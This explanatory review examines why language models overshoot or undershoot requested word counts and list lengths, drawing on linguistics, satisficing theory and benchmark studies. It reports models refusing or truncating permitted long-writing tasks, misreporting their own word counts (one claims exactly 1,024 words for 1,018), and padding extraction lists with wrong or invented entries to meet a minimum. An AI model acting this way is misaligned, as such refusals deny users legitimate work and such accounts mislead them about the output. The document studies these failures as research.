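# Why language models overshoot when asked to stop at enough

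## What it means to stop at a number

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. Many requests include a number, such as 100 words, three items or one small fix, and models often return some other amount. An answer overshoots when it contains more than the request calls for and undershoots when it contains less. We can't tell which has happened without knowing what the number meant.

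The request "give me three reasons" can set a floor, a ceiling or a point target, depending on what the reasons are for. A student collecting material for a debate needs at least three and would be glad of a fourth, since she can drop the weak ones later, so for her three is a floor. A speaker with room for three lines on a slide can manage with two good reasons but has no use for four, so for him three is a ceiling. Someone filling in a form with three boxes needs exactly three, which makes it a point target. A reply with five reasons serves the student but fails the speaker and the person filling in the form.

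Linguists have argued over this ambiguity for decades. In Laurence Horn's 1972 account, which the chapter *A scalar semantics for scalar readings of number words* sets out, "Kim read three of the articles" is strictly true if Kim read three or more. The listener infers the upper limit by assuming that a speaker who knew Kim had read four would have said four. This would explain why one can add "if not more" to the sentence without contradiction, whereas "if not fewer" sounds wrong.

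Later work, some of it Horn's own, cast doubt on the idea that the upper limit is only an inference. A person asked "Did you read three of the articles?" can answer "No, I read four of them" in an ordinary tone. Asked about "many" of the articles, the same person can answer "No, I read all of them" only with heavy stress on "all". If "three" meant "three or more", the first answer should need the same kind of stress. *Numerals denote degree quantifiers* (Kennedy and Syrett, 2019) reviews further evidence from an experiment with children. Greek-speaking five-year-olds rejected "two" as a description of a larger number about 65% of the time, though they accepted "some" more than 80% of the time when "all" was true. Young children are bad at the kind of inference that Horn's account needs, so their exact reading of "two" probably has another source.

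Kennedy and Syrett argue that the limits come from how the number combines with the rest of the sentence. A baseball player who "got three hits" got exactly three. One who "has to get three hits" to win a title also wins it with five, and one who "can make three errors" and still lead the league can also make none. "Give me three reasons" has no "has to" or "can", so its meaning depends on the purpose of the request, which people often leave out. *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (2020) tested BERT, an early language model from 2018, and found that it didn't consistently follow either the "exactly" or the "at least" reading.

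### Five payoff shapes

To make the readings easier to compare, the table gives invented payoffs for different amounts when the number in the request is 100. It also adds two payoff shapes that the "three reasons" example did not include.

| Shape | Typical wording | 50 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | "at least 100" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ceiling | "at most 100" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
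| Point target | "exactly 100" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Band | "between 90 and 110" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Satiation level | "more helps up to 100 and harms beyond it" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 | −1 |

In practice, a floor or a ceiling comes with an unstated requirement that the answer be useful, because an endless answer would satisfy a floor and an empty one would satisfy a ceiling. A band has both a floor and a ceiling. *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026) used bands of 15–20 and 30–40 words and counted a description outside its band as failing on length.

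Researchers who train models towards a point target usually soften the all-or-nothing row in the table, because it gives an answer of 99 words no more credit than an answer of ten. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, used the reward

max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c),

where L is the number of words written and c the number requested. With c at 100, answers of 90 and 110 words both earn 0.9, an answer of 150 earns 0.5, and an answer of 200 earns nothing, the same as a blank page. Ten words too many cost exactly as much as ten too few.

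A satiation level usually applies to a stock that an agent builds up over time, such as food or a resource in a simulation. Each added unit helps until the stock reaches that level and does harm after that, and the two rates can differ. In the table, harm grows twice as fast as benefit, so an agent that ends with 200 units is worse off than one with none. A request that states such a level contains a satiation condition.

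A prompt can require more items than exist. In *Padding to k*, Barali and Paudel (2026) gave a model an email containing one request and told it to list all the requests, with a format specification that required at least three entries. A truthful list could not meet that minimum. They decided beforehand that a correct answer gives the one request and stops, or notes that the list is short, and that filling the remaining entries with other text (padding) is a failure. They chose this rule partly because people write a format specification once for a whole pipeline, before anyone has seen the document, and because any filler would pass if the minimum took priority. Readers who think the minimum should take priority can still use their main measurement, since it only compares how many entries a model lists for the same document with and without the stated number.

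### Satisficing is a floor

The best-known theory of settling for enough comes from economics. In 1955, Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposed that people facing hard choices set an aspiration level and take an option that meets it, rather than looking for the best one. This strategy is now known as satisficing. Simon's model does not imply that a satisficing agent will stop at the number it was given.

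Simon's example is a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Any higher price is satisfactory and has a payoff of 1, while any lower price has a payoff of 0, so offers of $16,000 and $25,000 have the same payoff. In a draft of the paper, Simon (1953) called such payoff functions "flat", and later formal versions keep the flat part. *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (Li, Wang and Zhou, 2025) sets the payoff at 0 up to a threshold and 1 above it. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) describes a measure of loss that grows while rewards fall short of the satisfaction level and stays constant once they exceed it.

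Satisficing is the floor row of the table. A satisficer has no reason to either seek or avoid more than the threshold. In Simon's example, a seller who gets several offers that meet his price on the same day takes the highest. A satisficer stops searching once it reaches the threshold, but it doesn't limit how much it ends up with.

If extra output is penalized, a satisficer will tend to stop close to the threshold, but because of the penalty rather than the threshold. A language model has no such penalty for 300 surplus words unless its training supplied one. Simon also expected the aspiration level to move, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce, so an agent that reaches its number easily might then set a larger one. Some argue further that even a goal with a bounded payoff encourages excess, because an agent can always make a little surer that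 it has met the goal. An agent has a reason to stop at 100 only if the payoff decreases somewhere past 100, as it does in every row of the table except the floor.

### How a model ends an answer

Language models process text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as words. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) shows how the usual method builds tokens by repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair. In the string "abcababc", the most common pair is "ab", so it becomes a new symbol d and the string becomes "dcddc". Then "dc" becomes e, which leaves "ede", three tokens of unequal length in place of eight letters. In ordinary English, the most common words end up as single tokens and rarer ones split into several, so the number of steps a model takes to write 100 words varies.

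Zhang and colleagues give this as one reason models handle word limits badly, but it may not be the main one. Yuan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation*, asked models to number the units of a text one by one, and the models made fewer mistakes with words than with tokens.

A model writes one token at a time and ends its answer by selecting a special end-of-text token. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) proves that each step is equivalent to first choosing whether to stop and then, if the answer continues, choosing the next token. The length of an answer is the result of hundreds of these choices. If the chance of stopping were 1% at every step, answers would average about 100 tokens, but some 22% would run past 150 and about 40% would end within the first 50. To stop reliably at about 100 tokens, the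 chance of stopping has to stay near zero for most of the answer and then rise sharply at the right place, so it has to depend on something that tracks length.

There is some evidence that models carry such information. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (*How Much is Left?*, 2026) trained a linear probe to estimate output length from the internal states of models with seven to eight billion parameters. On natural-language datasets, its error was 57% to 88% of a statistical baseline's. When a model wrote "Wait" and began to revise itself, the probe's estimate rose by more than 70 tokens on average. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, blame poor length control on the lack of an internal representation of length. Both could be partly right, since a model might have a rough estimate of how much it will write but be unable to relate it to "100 words" in a request.

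Each stage of training affects when a language model stops. A base model, trained only to predict text, tends to end where a document of that kind would end. Developers then train it further on requests paired with good answers, which makes it an instruction-tuned model, and it picks up the typical lengths of those answers. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback. People, or other models, compare pairs of answers and record which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from this preference data to score answers, and the language model is trained to produce answers that score highly. If the judges or the reward model rate longer answers higher than shorter ones of equal quality, a tendency known as length bias, training can push the model to continue where it would otherwise have stopped.

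An agent, which is a language model with tools, adds an outer loop. It issues a command, such as editing a file or running a program, gets the result and continues. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that in Codex, the company's coding agent, the loop repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another command. Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for developers, describes the same rule for Claude. Asking what files are in a folder may take two or three turns, while restructuring a module and updating its tests can take dozens of commands over many turns. The rule depends only on whether the model writes a command or a message, so an agent that writes its closing message a third of the way through the job still ends the loop, and an agent that keeps finding things to improve keeps going.

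### Three causes that look alike

Suppose a model is asked for 100 words and writes 140. The cause can't be identified from the output alone. The model may have misread the number, treating an exact target or a maximum as a minimum. It may have lost count and misjudged where 100 words fell. Or its training may have left it inclined to continue even when the request clearly says to stop and counting isn't the problem.

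Lost count is the easiest to test for, because we can compare the target, the true length, and the model's own running count. If the running count is near 100 when the true length is 140, the model lost count. Giving it an accurate counter should then remove most of the excess. Lost count should also produce both overshoots and undershoots over many requests, and Zhang and colleagues describe models falling well short in some cases and running far too long in others. But a model that always undercounts will always overshoot, so consistent overshooting does not rule out lost count.

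Yuan and colleagues made roughly this comparison. They had models write down their count at intervals, then measured how far that count was from the true length and from the target. The models' plans were nearly faultless, and the word allocations that Llama-3.1-70B drew up for the parts of an answer added up to the target with no measurable error. Counting contributed most to the final miss, followed by identifying the words, then by the gap between the model's count and the target. This is good evidence that losing count matters for word limits, at least in models from 2024. It is weaker evidence about overshoot, because all these measures are absolute values, which discard the direction of the miss. Some models also ended their answers early when they had to write down their count very often, so the test itself produced undershoot.

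Changing only the wording of a request shows whether a model misreads the number. A model that takes "100 words" as a minimum should write about as much for "100 words" as for "at least 100 words", and it should stop overshooting when the request says "at most 100 words". If it still overshoots with that wording and an accurate count, the remaining explanation is that it favours more. This preference is easiest to isolate in tasks that need hardly any counting, such as writing a list of three numbered items or running a simulation that displays the current resource level at every step.

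These tests do not cleanly separate misreading from favouring more. Training that rewarded longer answers could have taught a model to treat a bare number as a minimum. The rewording test would then classify the overshoot as misreading, and a clearer request would fix it, even though the habit came from the reward. Undershoot also has three possible explanations. A model that stops at 60 words when asked for 100 may have read 100 as a maximum, overcounted, or learned to prefer short answers.

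## Requests for a set number of words

We can test whether a model treats a requested length as a minimum, a maximum or an exact target by giving it the same task with each wording. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this with 26 models in *LIFEBench*. They used 360 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese: 120 questions, 120 pieces of creative writing, 80 reasoning problems and 40 documents to summarize. For each task, they set ten lengths, doubling from 16 to 8,192 words (characters for Chinese), and asked for an answer "equal to", "at most" or "at least" each length, making 10,800 requests in total.

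They measured each miss by its length deviation,

(L − c) / c,

where L is again the number of words written and c the number requested. An answer of 150 words to a request for 100 has a deviation of +50%, and one of 50 words has a deviation of −50%. A blank page scores −100%, and there is no upper limit.

Averages of this measure can mislead, because overshoot and undershoot cancel. A model that answers one 64-word request with nothing and another with 128 words has an average deviation of zero. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues therefore also converted each deviation into a score from 0 to 100, with a heavier penalty for undershoot than for overshoot. When a request says "at most", every answer below the limit scores 100, as does every answer above the limit when a request says "at least".

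### Scores under the three wordings

| Model | "Equal to" | "At most" | "At least" |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 75.4 | 99.5 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.0 | 96.1 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 49.1 | 97.0 | 72.6 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 48.7 | 99.9 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1 | 82.3 | 71.8 |

Only three of the 26 models reached 60 under "equal to", while 19 scored above 90 under "at most" and six did so under "at least".

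Much of GPT-4o's 97.0 on ceilings comes from limits that are easy to meet, since any answer of ordinary length satisfies "at most 8,192 words". In an extra test with a ceiling of 16,384 words, GPT-4o got a perfect score by writing about 650 words, or 4% of the limit. Short ceilings are a better test because an ordinary answer would exceed them. GPT-4o scored 98.4 at 16 words, with a low of 89.2 at 128 words, whereas Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.8 at 16 words. A high score at short ceilings shows that a model can keep its answer short when the request clearly sets a maximum, but not that it can hit a target length.

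The "at least" scores have the opposite weakness, because ordinary answers often meet the lower minimums anyway. GPT-4o scored above 99 at every minimum up to 512 words, but 1.9 at 8,192 words.

When the request said "equal to 512 words", GPT-4o's answers averaged 10% over in English and 23% over in Chinese. With "at most 512 words", its average excess across both languages was 3%, counting answers under the limit as zero. A strong tendency to keep writing regardless of the request would not shrink this much with a change of wording. But this doesn't prove that the model misread "equal to" as a minimum, because a model that counts badly can also stay under a limit by aiming lower, for example at 450 words.

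For very long requested lengths, the wording made little difference. Asked for 16,384 words, GPT-4o wrote roughly 1,000 words on average for "equal to", 1,150 for "at least" and 650 for "at most". The averages fall in the expected order, but "at least" added only about 150 words compared with "equal to".

### The direction of the misses

The next table gives average length deviations for English requests under "equal to", from the appendices of *LIFEBench*.

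| Model | 16 | 64 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −7% | +4% | +12% | +10% | −7% | −46% | −75% | −88% |
| o3-mini | +1% | +1% | +1% | +1% | +5% | +7% | +4% | −80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +41% | −5% | +1% | −6% | −13% | −23% | −36% | −48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +6% | +2% | +4% | +27% | +50% | +37% | +17% | −17% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | −41% | −33% | −14% | −19% | −8% | −2% | −21% | −61% |

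All five models undershoot at 8,192 words, but their results otherwise have little in common. Gemini 2.5 Pro overshoots most in the middle of the range, around 1,000 words, while Doubao-1.5-Pro undershoots at every length. The table therefore doesn't show that models generally write too much, even when the limit is short.

GPT-4o's percentages, converted back into words, show that it wrote about 950, 1,100, 1,000 and 1,000 words when asked for 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192. Asking for more than 1,024 words had almost no effect. GPT-4o could return up to 16,384 tokens at a time, so its output limit wasn't the reason. The limit could have been a reason for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the DeepSeek models and the Qwen3 models, which could return only 8,192 tokens, too few for 8,192 words of ordinary English.

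The averages for 16-word requests need some caution, because a few very long answers can dominate them. A single 2,000-word reply to a 16-word request has a deviation of +12,400%, which would raise a model's average over the 180 English tasks by 69 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's +41% could therefore come from a handful of such overlong answers.

Most models also wrote more relative to the limit in Chinese than in English. With a limit of 128, GPT-4o averaged 2% under in English and 34% over in Chinese. Many Chinese words have two characters, so a model that tracked words instead of characters would exceed a character limit, though nobody has shown that this is the cause.

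### Whether losing count is enough

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested whether models can accurately report how much they have written. In 60 of the tasks, with requested lengths from 128 to 8,192 words, they told each model to end its answer with the true word count "rather than the instructed target".

Most models wrote too much when the limit was short and too little when it was long. They underestimated their length in the first case and overestimated it in the second, and in both cases they reported a count closer to the requested number than the true count was. For instance, a model asked for 128 words might write 160 and report 140, and one asked for 4,096 might write 1,500 and report 3,000.

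This pattern could arise because models lose count and stop at the wrong place, or because they never count and report a number close to the one requested. GLM-4-9B-Chat seems to have done the second, since its reports matched the request even when its answers did not. A count written after the answer also can't show what the model was tracking when it stopped.

A second experiment tested whether models could count as they wrote by having them insert a marker after every 100 words. At short and moderate lengths, most models placed the markers close to 100 words apart. At longer lengths, some became much less accurate, and the gaps in Qwen2.5-7B's answers ranged from 50 to 800 words, while o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on stayed accurate throughout. Many models can therefore measure out 100 words repeatedly when the task requires it, but they may not do so when they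 are only given a total to reach.

The models that reported their own output length most accurately, including o3-mini, also tended to follow length requests best. These models are stronger in many other ways too, so this is weak evidence that better counting causes better length control. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) provides stronger evidence by comparing words and tokens within a single model. Llama-3.1-8B estimated its length much better in words than in tokens, and it also followed word limits better than token limits. The estimates of all three models in that study got worse as the text got longer. The paper also tests live length feedback, which is a more direct way to check the cause.

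Losing count does not fully explain the undershoots, because some are too large. To explain why GPT-4o stopped at 1,000 words when asked for 4,096, its count would have to be about four times too high. Some models also said they would not write the full amount, which is a refusal rather than a counting error. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues searched the answers for refusal phrases and found that at 8,192 words, on average, more than 10% of answers either declined the task or announced that they would only do part of it. For o1-mini and o3-mini the share was close to half, which explains much of o3-mini's fall from +4% at 4,096 words to −80% at 8,192. The researchers suspect that the refusals are a side effect of safety training, although they also saw them from a base model.

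### A pull towards a habitual length

A different explanation starts from the length a model would write if the request contained no number. Suppose that this habitual length is 400 words and that a stated number moves the model only part of the way from there. In an invented example, the logarithm of the output length is 0.8 of the log of the target plus 0.2 of the log of 400:

log L = 0.8 log c + 0.2 log 400.

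A request for 64 words then yields about 92, an overshoot of 44%. A request for 4,096 words yields about 2,570, an undershoot of 37%, and a request for 400 words yields exactly 400. A bias towards a habitual length of 400 words produces both errors, without any general bias towards longer text. A researcher who tested only short limits would conclude that the model writes too much, and one who tested only long limits would conclude that it writes too little.

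In the self-report experiment, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues fitted the same type of curve, L = e^b × c^a, to each model's real and reported lengths. If a is below 1, the curve is flatter than the line on which output equals target, and it crosses that line at the habitual length. In the example, a is 0.8 and e^b is about 3.3.

This explanation is compatible with lost count, since poor counting could cause the pull toward the usual length. The less a writer trusts their count of what they have written, the more they should rely on how long such texts usually are.

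In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models 28 contested questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, with word caps from 50 to 1,000 or no cap. They measured the length of the responses, which gives a rare chance to check the idea. The table gives average lengths in words for four of the models.

| Model | No cap | Cap of 50 | Cap of 200 | Cap of 1,000 |
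|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 422 | 49 | 190 | 881 |
| Kimi K3 | 441 | 48 | 190 | 732 |
| GPT-4o | 268 | 45 | 185 | 504 |
| Grok 4 | 181 | 36 | 107 | 280 |

Surprisingly, all eight models wrote more under the 1,000-word cap (last column) than with no cap, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 422 words with no cap, which was already within the limit, but more than twice as many with the cap. The models seem to have treated the cap partly as a target, or as a hint about how thorough an answer the user wanted.

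We can use these figures to calculate how strongly the stated number pulled each model away from its habitual length. In the invented example, the target had a weight of 0.8. At the cap of 1,000, the weight was about 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.6 for Kimi K3 and 0.25 for Grok 4. So the idea works for numbers above the habitual length, though the weight varies a lot between models.

The prediction fails for the short caps. With a weight of 0.85, Claude Sonnet 4.5 should have written about 69 words under the cap of 50, and Grok 4 about 130. They wrote 49 and 36. No model's average exceeded any of the caps. This test is not quite fair, because a cap favors answers below the number, while an instruction to write a length "equal to" the number does not. But GPT-4o's English answers in *LIFEBench* were also close to the target at short lengths, with average deviations of 12% or less for targets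 up to 1,024 words.

GPT-4o's long answers don't fit the formula either. The formula predicts a fivefold increase in length between requests for 1,024 and 8,192 words, but GPT-4o showed almost none. This looks more like a limit on the length of a single answer than a gentle pull toward a habitual length. The habitual-length explanation is therefore better supported for undershoot at medium lengths than for overshoot at short ones, and the longest requests probably need a separate explanation.

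### Very short answers

Counting should matter least when the answer is only a few words long. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces WISE, a test built from 100 simple tasks that call for answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. The researchers worded each length requirement in several ways and ran up to thirteen models three times on each version. They left two Gemini models out of their main results because the saved answers were so short that they suspected a data collection fault.

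With the plain wording, "Answer using exactly N words", the other eleven models hit the number 49.5% of the time. With "Avoid using any number of words other than N", they hit it 28.9% of the time. A second run gave almost the same rates and recorded the direction of the misses:

| Wording | Exact | Too short | Too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words" | 49.2% | 31.5% | 19.3% |
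| "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | 27.9% | 33.7% | 38.4% |
| "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" | 34.0% | 52.1% | 13.9% |
| "Use no word count except N" | 18.7% | 44.0% | 37.3% |

Losing count can't easily explain the differences between these rows, because the model has the same number of words to count in each. The meaning is also clear to people. Five annotators read each wording with each of the four target lengths. For every wording, at least 90% of their judgements were that it required exactly N words.

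Compliance also fell when Zhan and colleagues used a positive sentence that puts the number at the end, "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", so the word "avoid" isn't the only problem. Among the nine models in that comparison, compliance was 54.9% with the plain wording, 36.7% with this sentence and 33.8% with "avoid". The effect of "avoid" varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 82.3% with the plain wording to 79.0% with "avoid", whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped from 54.7% to 4.7%.

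With the plain wording, answers were more often too short than too long. This is evidence against a general tendency to write too much, and against a pull towards any fixed length of several hundred words. The examples suggest that models often gave the natural answer to the question, whatever its length, so any habitual length would depend on the question. When asked for the chemical symbol of gold in five words, GPT-5.5 once replied "Au". GPT-4o mini answered another request for five words with "The capital of France is Paris", which has six.

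Most of these misses were small. The average error was 0.71 words with the plain wording, though it rose to 2.96 with "avoid". When Zhan and colleagues accepted anything from 8 to 12 words, six of the models complied 89.4% of the time with the plain wording, 85.8% when directly forbidden to leave the range, and 80.6% with an "avoid" wording. For most purposes, the range test is closer to what people need, since few users would notice one extra word. The exact test is also harder than normal use because the researchers ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off.

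Wording matters for longer texts as well. In *BELLMAN*, Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked several models to summarize 100 technical papers at target lengths from 100 to 1,000 words. Larger models generally came closer to the target than smaller ones from the same family. They tried three wordings with Gemma 3 27B, and changing "in N words" to "in exactly N words" brought the summaries much closer to the target. This suggests that the model treated the number alone as approximate, as many people would, and could come closer when asked for an exact count.

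### Reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can draft and count words first. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues studied how Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this. For a 16-word story, the model wrote several versions, numbered every word and corrected the drafts that came out at 15, which took 466 words of reasoning. For a 1,024-word story, it wrote nearly 6,000 words of reasoning and counted sentence by sentence, but it counted a nine-word sentence as ten words and a 23-word sentence as 19. The final text had 1,018 words, though the model gave its length as exactly 1,024. That is close enough for nearly any use, but the reasoning was several times as long as the answer, and the method failed at 8,192 words.

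Reasoning doesn't always help. *LIFEBench* includes six pairs of closely related models, one with reasoning and one without. Under "equal to", the reasoning model scored higher in four pairs and lower in two. *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on instructions that a program can check, such as word limits and required keywords. When told to reason step by step, 13 out of 14 models followed fewer of the instructions. Llama-3-8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly changed. Exceeding the word limit was a common failure, and it tended to happen when models reasoned about the content and neglected the simpler constraints. So reasoning seems to help when the model uses it to count, but it can hurt if it leads the model to find more to say.

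### Length limits on newer models

Most of the models in *LIFEBench* are now well behind the best ones, and 2026 tests show clear progress on short texts. *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026) compared how people and models write critiques of images. Without a stated length, the models wrote three to seven times as much as people, whose critiques averaged 54 words. When the request gave a range, such as 30 to 60 words, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6 and Gemma 4 31B stayed inside it every time. Three older and weaker models did so less than half the time. The newer models therefore wrote long critiques by default, and stating a range was enough to change that.

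On longer tasks, models differ in how well they keep to a word limit. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave models ten to twelve documents about an invented military crisis and asked for a planning brief that covered twelve steps of analysis. The prompt set a limit of 3,000 words, and the researchers cut off anything beyond that before grading. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote 5,239 words on average, 75% over the limit, and exceeded it in all 30 of its briefs. Claude Opus 5 averaged 3,654 words and exceeded the limit in 27 of 30. GPT-6 Astra averaged 2,333 words and stayed within the limit in all 50 of its briefs.

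GPT-6 Astra had more useful material than it included under the cap, since its briefs scored higher when the researchers removed it. The other two models had the same cap and exceeded it, at a length that GPT-4o could not reach in *LIFEBench*, where it averaged about 1,400 words when asked for at least 2,048 or at least 4,096. The task probably contributed, since twelve steps and a thick packet of documents call for a longer response than a question about capital punishment. A request to cover everything in under 3,000 words can also set conflicting goals, and a model that puts coverage first will overshoot even if it reads the number correctly and counts well.

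## Requests for a set number of items

A model is unlikely to lose count of three numbered entries, so when a list is too long, the model probably misread the number or preferred to give more. The user may also ask for more items than exist. A model can always write another 50 words, but it can't truthfully list three requests from an email that contains only one.

To study such shortages, Barali and Paudel took 558 documents that other researchers had already annotated, including emails, meeting transcripts, receipts, job ads and medical case reports, and established how many items of a given kind each one held, from none to six. To check these counts, each author counted the items in 40 documents without seeing the established numbers. One matched them on 35 documents and the other on 38. They then asked eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to list one, three or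 five of the items. The models ranged from 0.8 to 32 billion parameters.

The email with one request, mentioned earlier, is about dividing up legal costs. The sender, Alan, asks a colleague what percentage of the colleague's time will go on certain matters, and adds that the accounting group knows the answer will be a guess. A schema, which specifies the output's format, required at least three entries. Qwen3.5-9B returned exactly three: Alan's question, his remark about the accounting group, and his sign-off, "Thanks, Alan".

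The model invented nothing here. A program that checked the format, or looked up each entry in the email, would accept the list.

### Lists with and without a number

A list over-counts if it has more entries than the document has true items, not counting repeats and placeholders such as "N/A". Models often over-count even when the prompt contains no number, so Barali and Paudel compared lists made with and without one. Suppose a model finds two "requests" in Alan's email when the prompt has no number and three when it sets a minimum of three. The difference shows that the minimum added one entry, and it excludes the error the model was already making.

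They tested the minimum in two ways. A shown minimum appears in the prompt, but the model can still return a shorter list. An enforced minimum uses the same prompt, but the software running the model blocks any token that would close the list early. The table gives results for documents with fewer true items than requested, averaged over the eight models and over requests for three and five items. The three middle columns compare the length of each list with the number requested, and they omit only unreadable lists.

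| Condition | Over-counts | Shorter than number | Equal to number | Longer than number | True items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No number | 34.5% | 70.0% | 5.6% | 17.4% | 17.0% |
| "Up to" in words | 42.7% | 65.6% | 24.0% | 6.6% | 20.0% |
| "Exactly" in words | 50.9% | 50.1% | 39.0% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| Shown maximum | 35.7% | 68.0% | 15.5% | 9.2% | 20.9% |
| Shown minimum | 55.4% | 37.1% | 35.5% | 17.0% | 18.2% |
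| Enforced minimum | 90.1% | 0.6% | 71.8% | 27.5% | 8.6% |

Showing a minimum raised the share of lists that over-counted by about 20 percentage points. The 90.1% rate under an enforced minimum is less informative because the software made a short list almost impossible, although a model could still have filled the spare places with "none found". Only 4% of these lists admitted a shortage, in this or any other way, without also padding.

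Models padded 34.5% of lists even when the prompt gave no number, which makes the other rates harder to interpret. Barali and Paudel therefore separately analyzed the documents for which a model's list was exactly the right length when the prompt gave no number. When they added a minimum to the prompt, the models padded 35.2% of these lists. When they added a maximum, which changes the prompt just as much, the models padded 5.0%.

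A model with a low over-count when given no number could still have a high one when shown a minimum. Gemma 4 31B had the lowest over-count of the eight models with no number, at 14.4%, but it reached 62.5% with a shown minimum. Ministral 3 14B rose only from 50.2% to 67.7%. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, wrote so many unreadable answers that its results mean little. Excluding it, the average over-count rises from 35.0% with no number to 59.8% with a shown minimum. Six more open-weight models run through online services, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also wrote longer lists when shown a minimum.

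Most of the padding was text from the source that was the wrong kind of item. On a receipt with one purchase, Qwen3.5-9B listed the cream cheese, "SUB TOTAL" and "GRAND TOTAL". Other entries were invented. Ministral 3 14B, for example, added a contrast agent "(if applicable)" to a patient's three medications. When the models were shown a minimum number of items, the researchers' matching program classed 63% of the extra entries as source text of the wrong kind and 30% as inventions. Correcting for the program's errors lowered the share of inventions to about 23%. Looking up each entry in the source catches nearly all the inventions, but 47% of the extra entries still pass that check.

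Models make the same kind of mistake when the request sets no minimum. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, had models extract names and other details from reports on cyberattacks. An estimated 65.6% of the wrong entries were things the reports mentioned only as background, and 1.2% had no support in the reports. So a minimum seems to make an ordinary extraction error more frequent rather than cause a new one.

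Minimums of three or five are rare. In a collection of 9,542 real schemas, Barali and Paudel found that 7.7% set a minimum of at least one on a list of text entries or records, and only 0.3% set a minimum of two or more. A minimum of one increases errors when a document contains nothing to list. On such documents, models listed at least one entry 34.9% of the time when given no minimum, 42.3% when shown a minimum of one, and 82.4% when the software enforced it.

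### A target or a preference for more

Where a document held at least as many true items as the minimum, showing the minimum made lists slightly shorter, by 0.15 entries on average. If models simply favoured longer lists, the minimum should have lengthened these lists too. Raising the minimum from three to five on the same document added 0.61 entries, so its size also mattered.

When a minimum was shown, the share of lists with exactly the requested number of entries also rose, from 5.6% to 35.5%, while the share with more entries stayed at about 17%. A minimum of three permits a list of eight, so a model that tended to produce longer lists would not be expected to stop at three.

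Stating a number in words moved list lengths toward that number from both above and below. With "exactly", far fewer lists exceeded the number (4.9%, down from 17.4%), but fewer fell short of it too, so more lists contained false entries. "Up to" had a weaker version of the same effect, raising over-counting from 34.5% to 42.7%, even though a request for up to three items allows a list of one. Similarly, models in the previous section wrote more with a 1,000-word cap than with no cap.

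Both kinds of wording lengthened short lists but cut some very long lists by more, so lists became shorter on average, by between 0.43 and 1.02 entries. A researcher who measured only the average would have concluded that asking for "exactly three" reduces padding.

Some of this may come from the wording rather than the number. The versions that gave the number in words replaced "List all the requests" with sentences such as "Return the top three requests", and that change alone might shorten the list. The schema versions kept the original instruction, and adding a maximum to them barely changed over-counting, so including a number doesn't always cause padding.

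Barali and Paudel conclude that models treat the count as a target. That is accurate for numbers in words, but a little too simple for the schema. Lists already above a shown minimum mostly stayed above it, as they should, and a shown maximum shortened long lists without lengthening many short ones. The models therefore seem to distinguish minimums from maximums. However, when the minimum is higher than the number of true items, they wrongly lengthen the list to reach it.

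Models may also have a separate habit of listing too much. A third of the lists had too many items even though their prompts gave no number, so a target can't explain the excess.

### Attempts to prevent the padding

The simplest remedy is to tell the model that a short list is acceptable. Barali and Paudel added the line "If the document contains fewer than three, list all available ones" to prompts that stated a minimum, changing the number to match. Over-counting fell from 55.4% to 31.0%, slightly below the rate with no number. But the models also missed 24.3% of the true items, up from 18.2%. Even with the added line, several of the larger models (Kimi K3, Qwen3-235B and two DeepSeek models) listed 0.30 to 0.53 more entries than they did with no number.

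When the software enforces the minimum, a developer can let the model fill spare places with "N/A". This reduced over-counting from 90.1% to 51.0%. The two smallest models hardly used the option and still padded more than 80% of their lists, while Ministral 3 14B padded 24.3%, down from 97.2%. But Ministral also missed 29.4% of the true items, about three times as many as with the enforced minimum alone.

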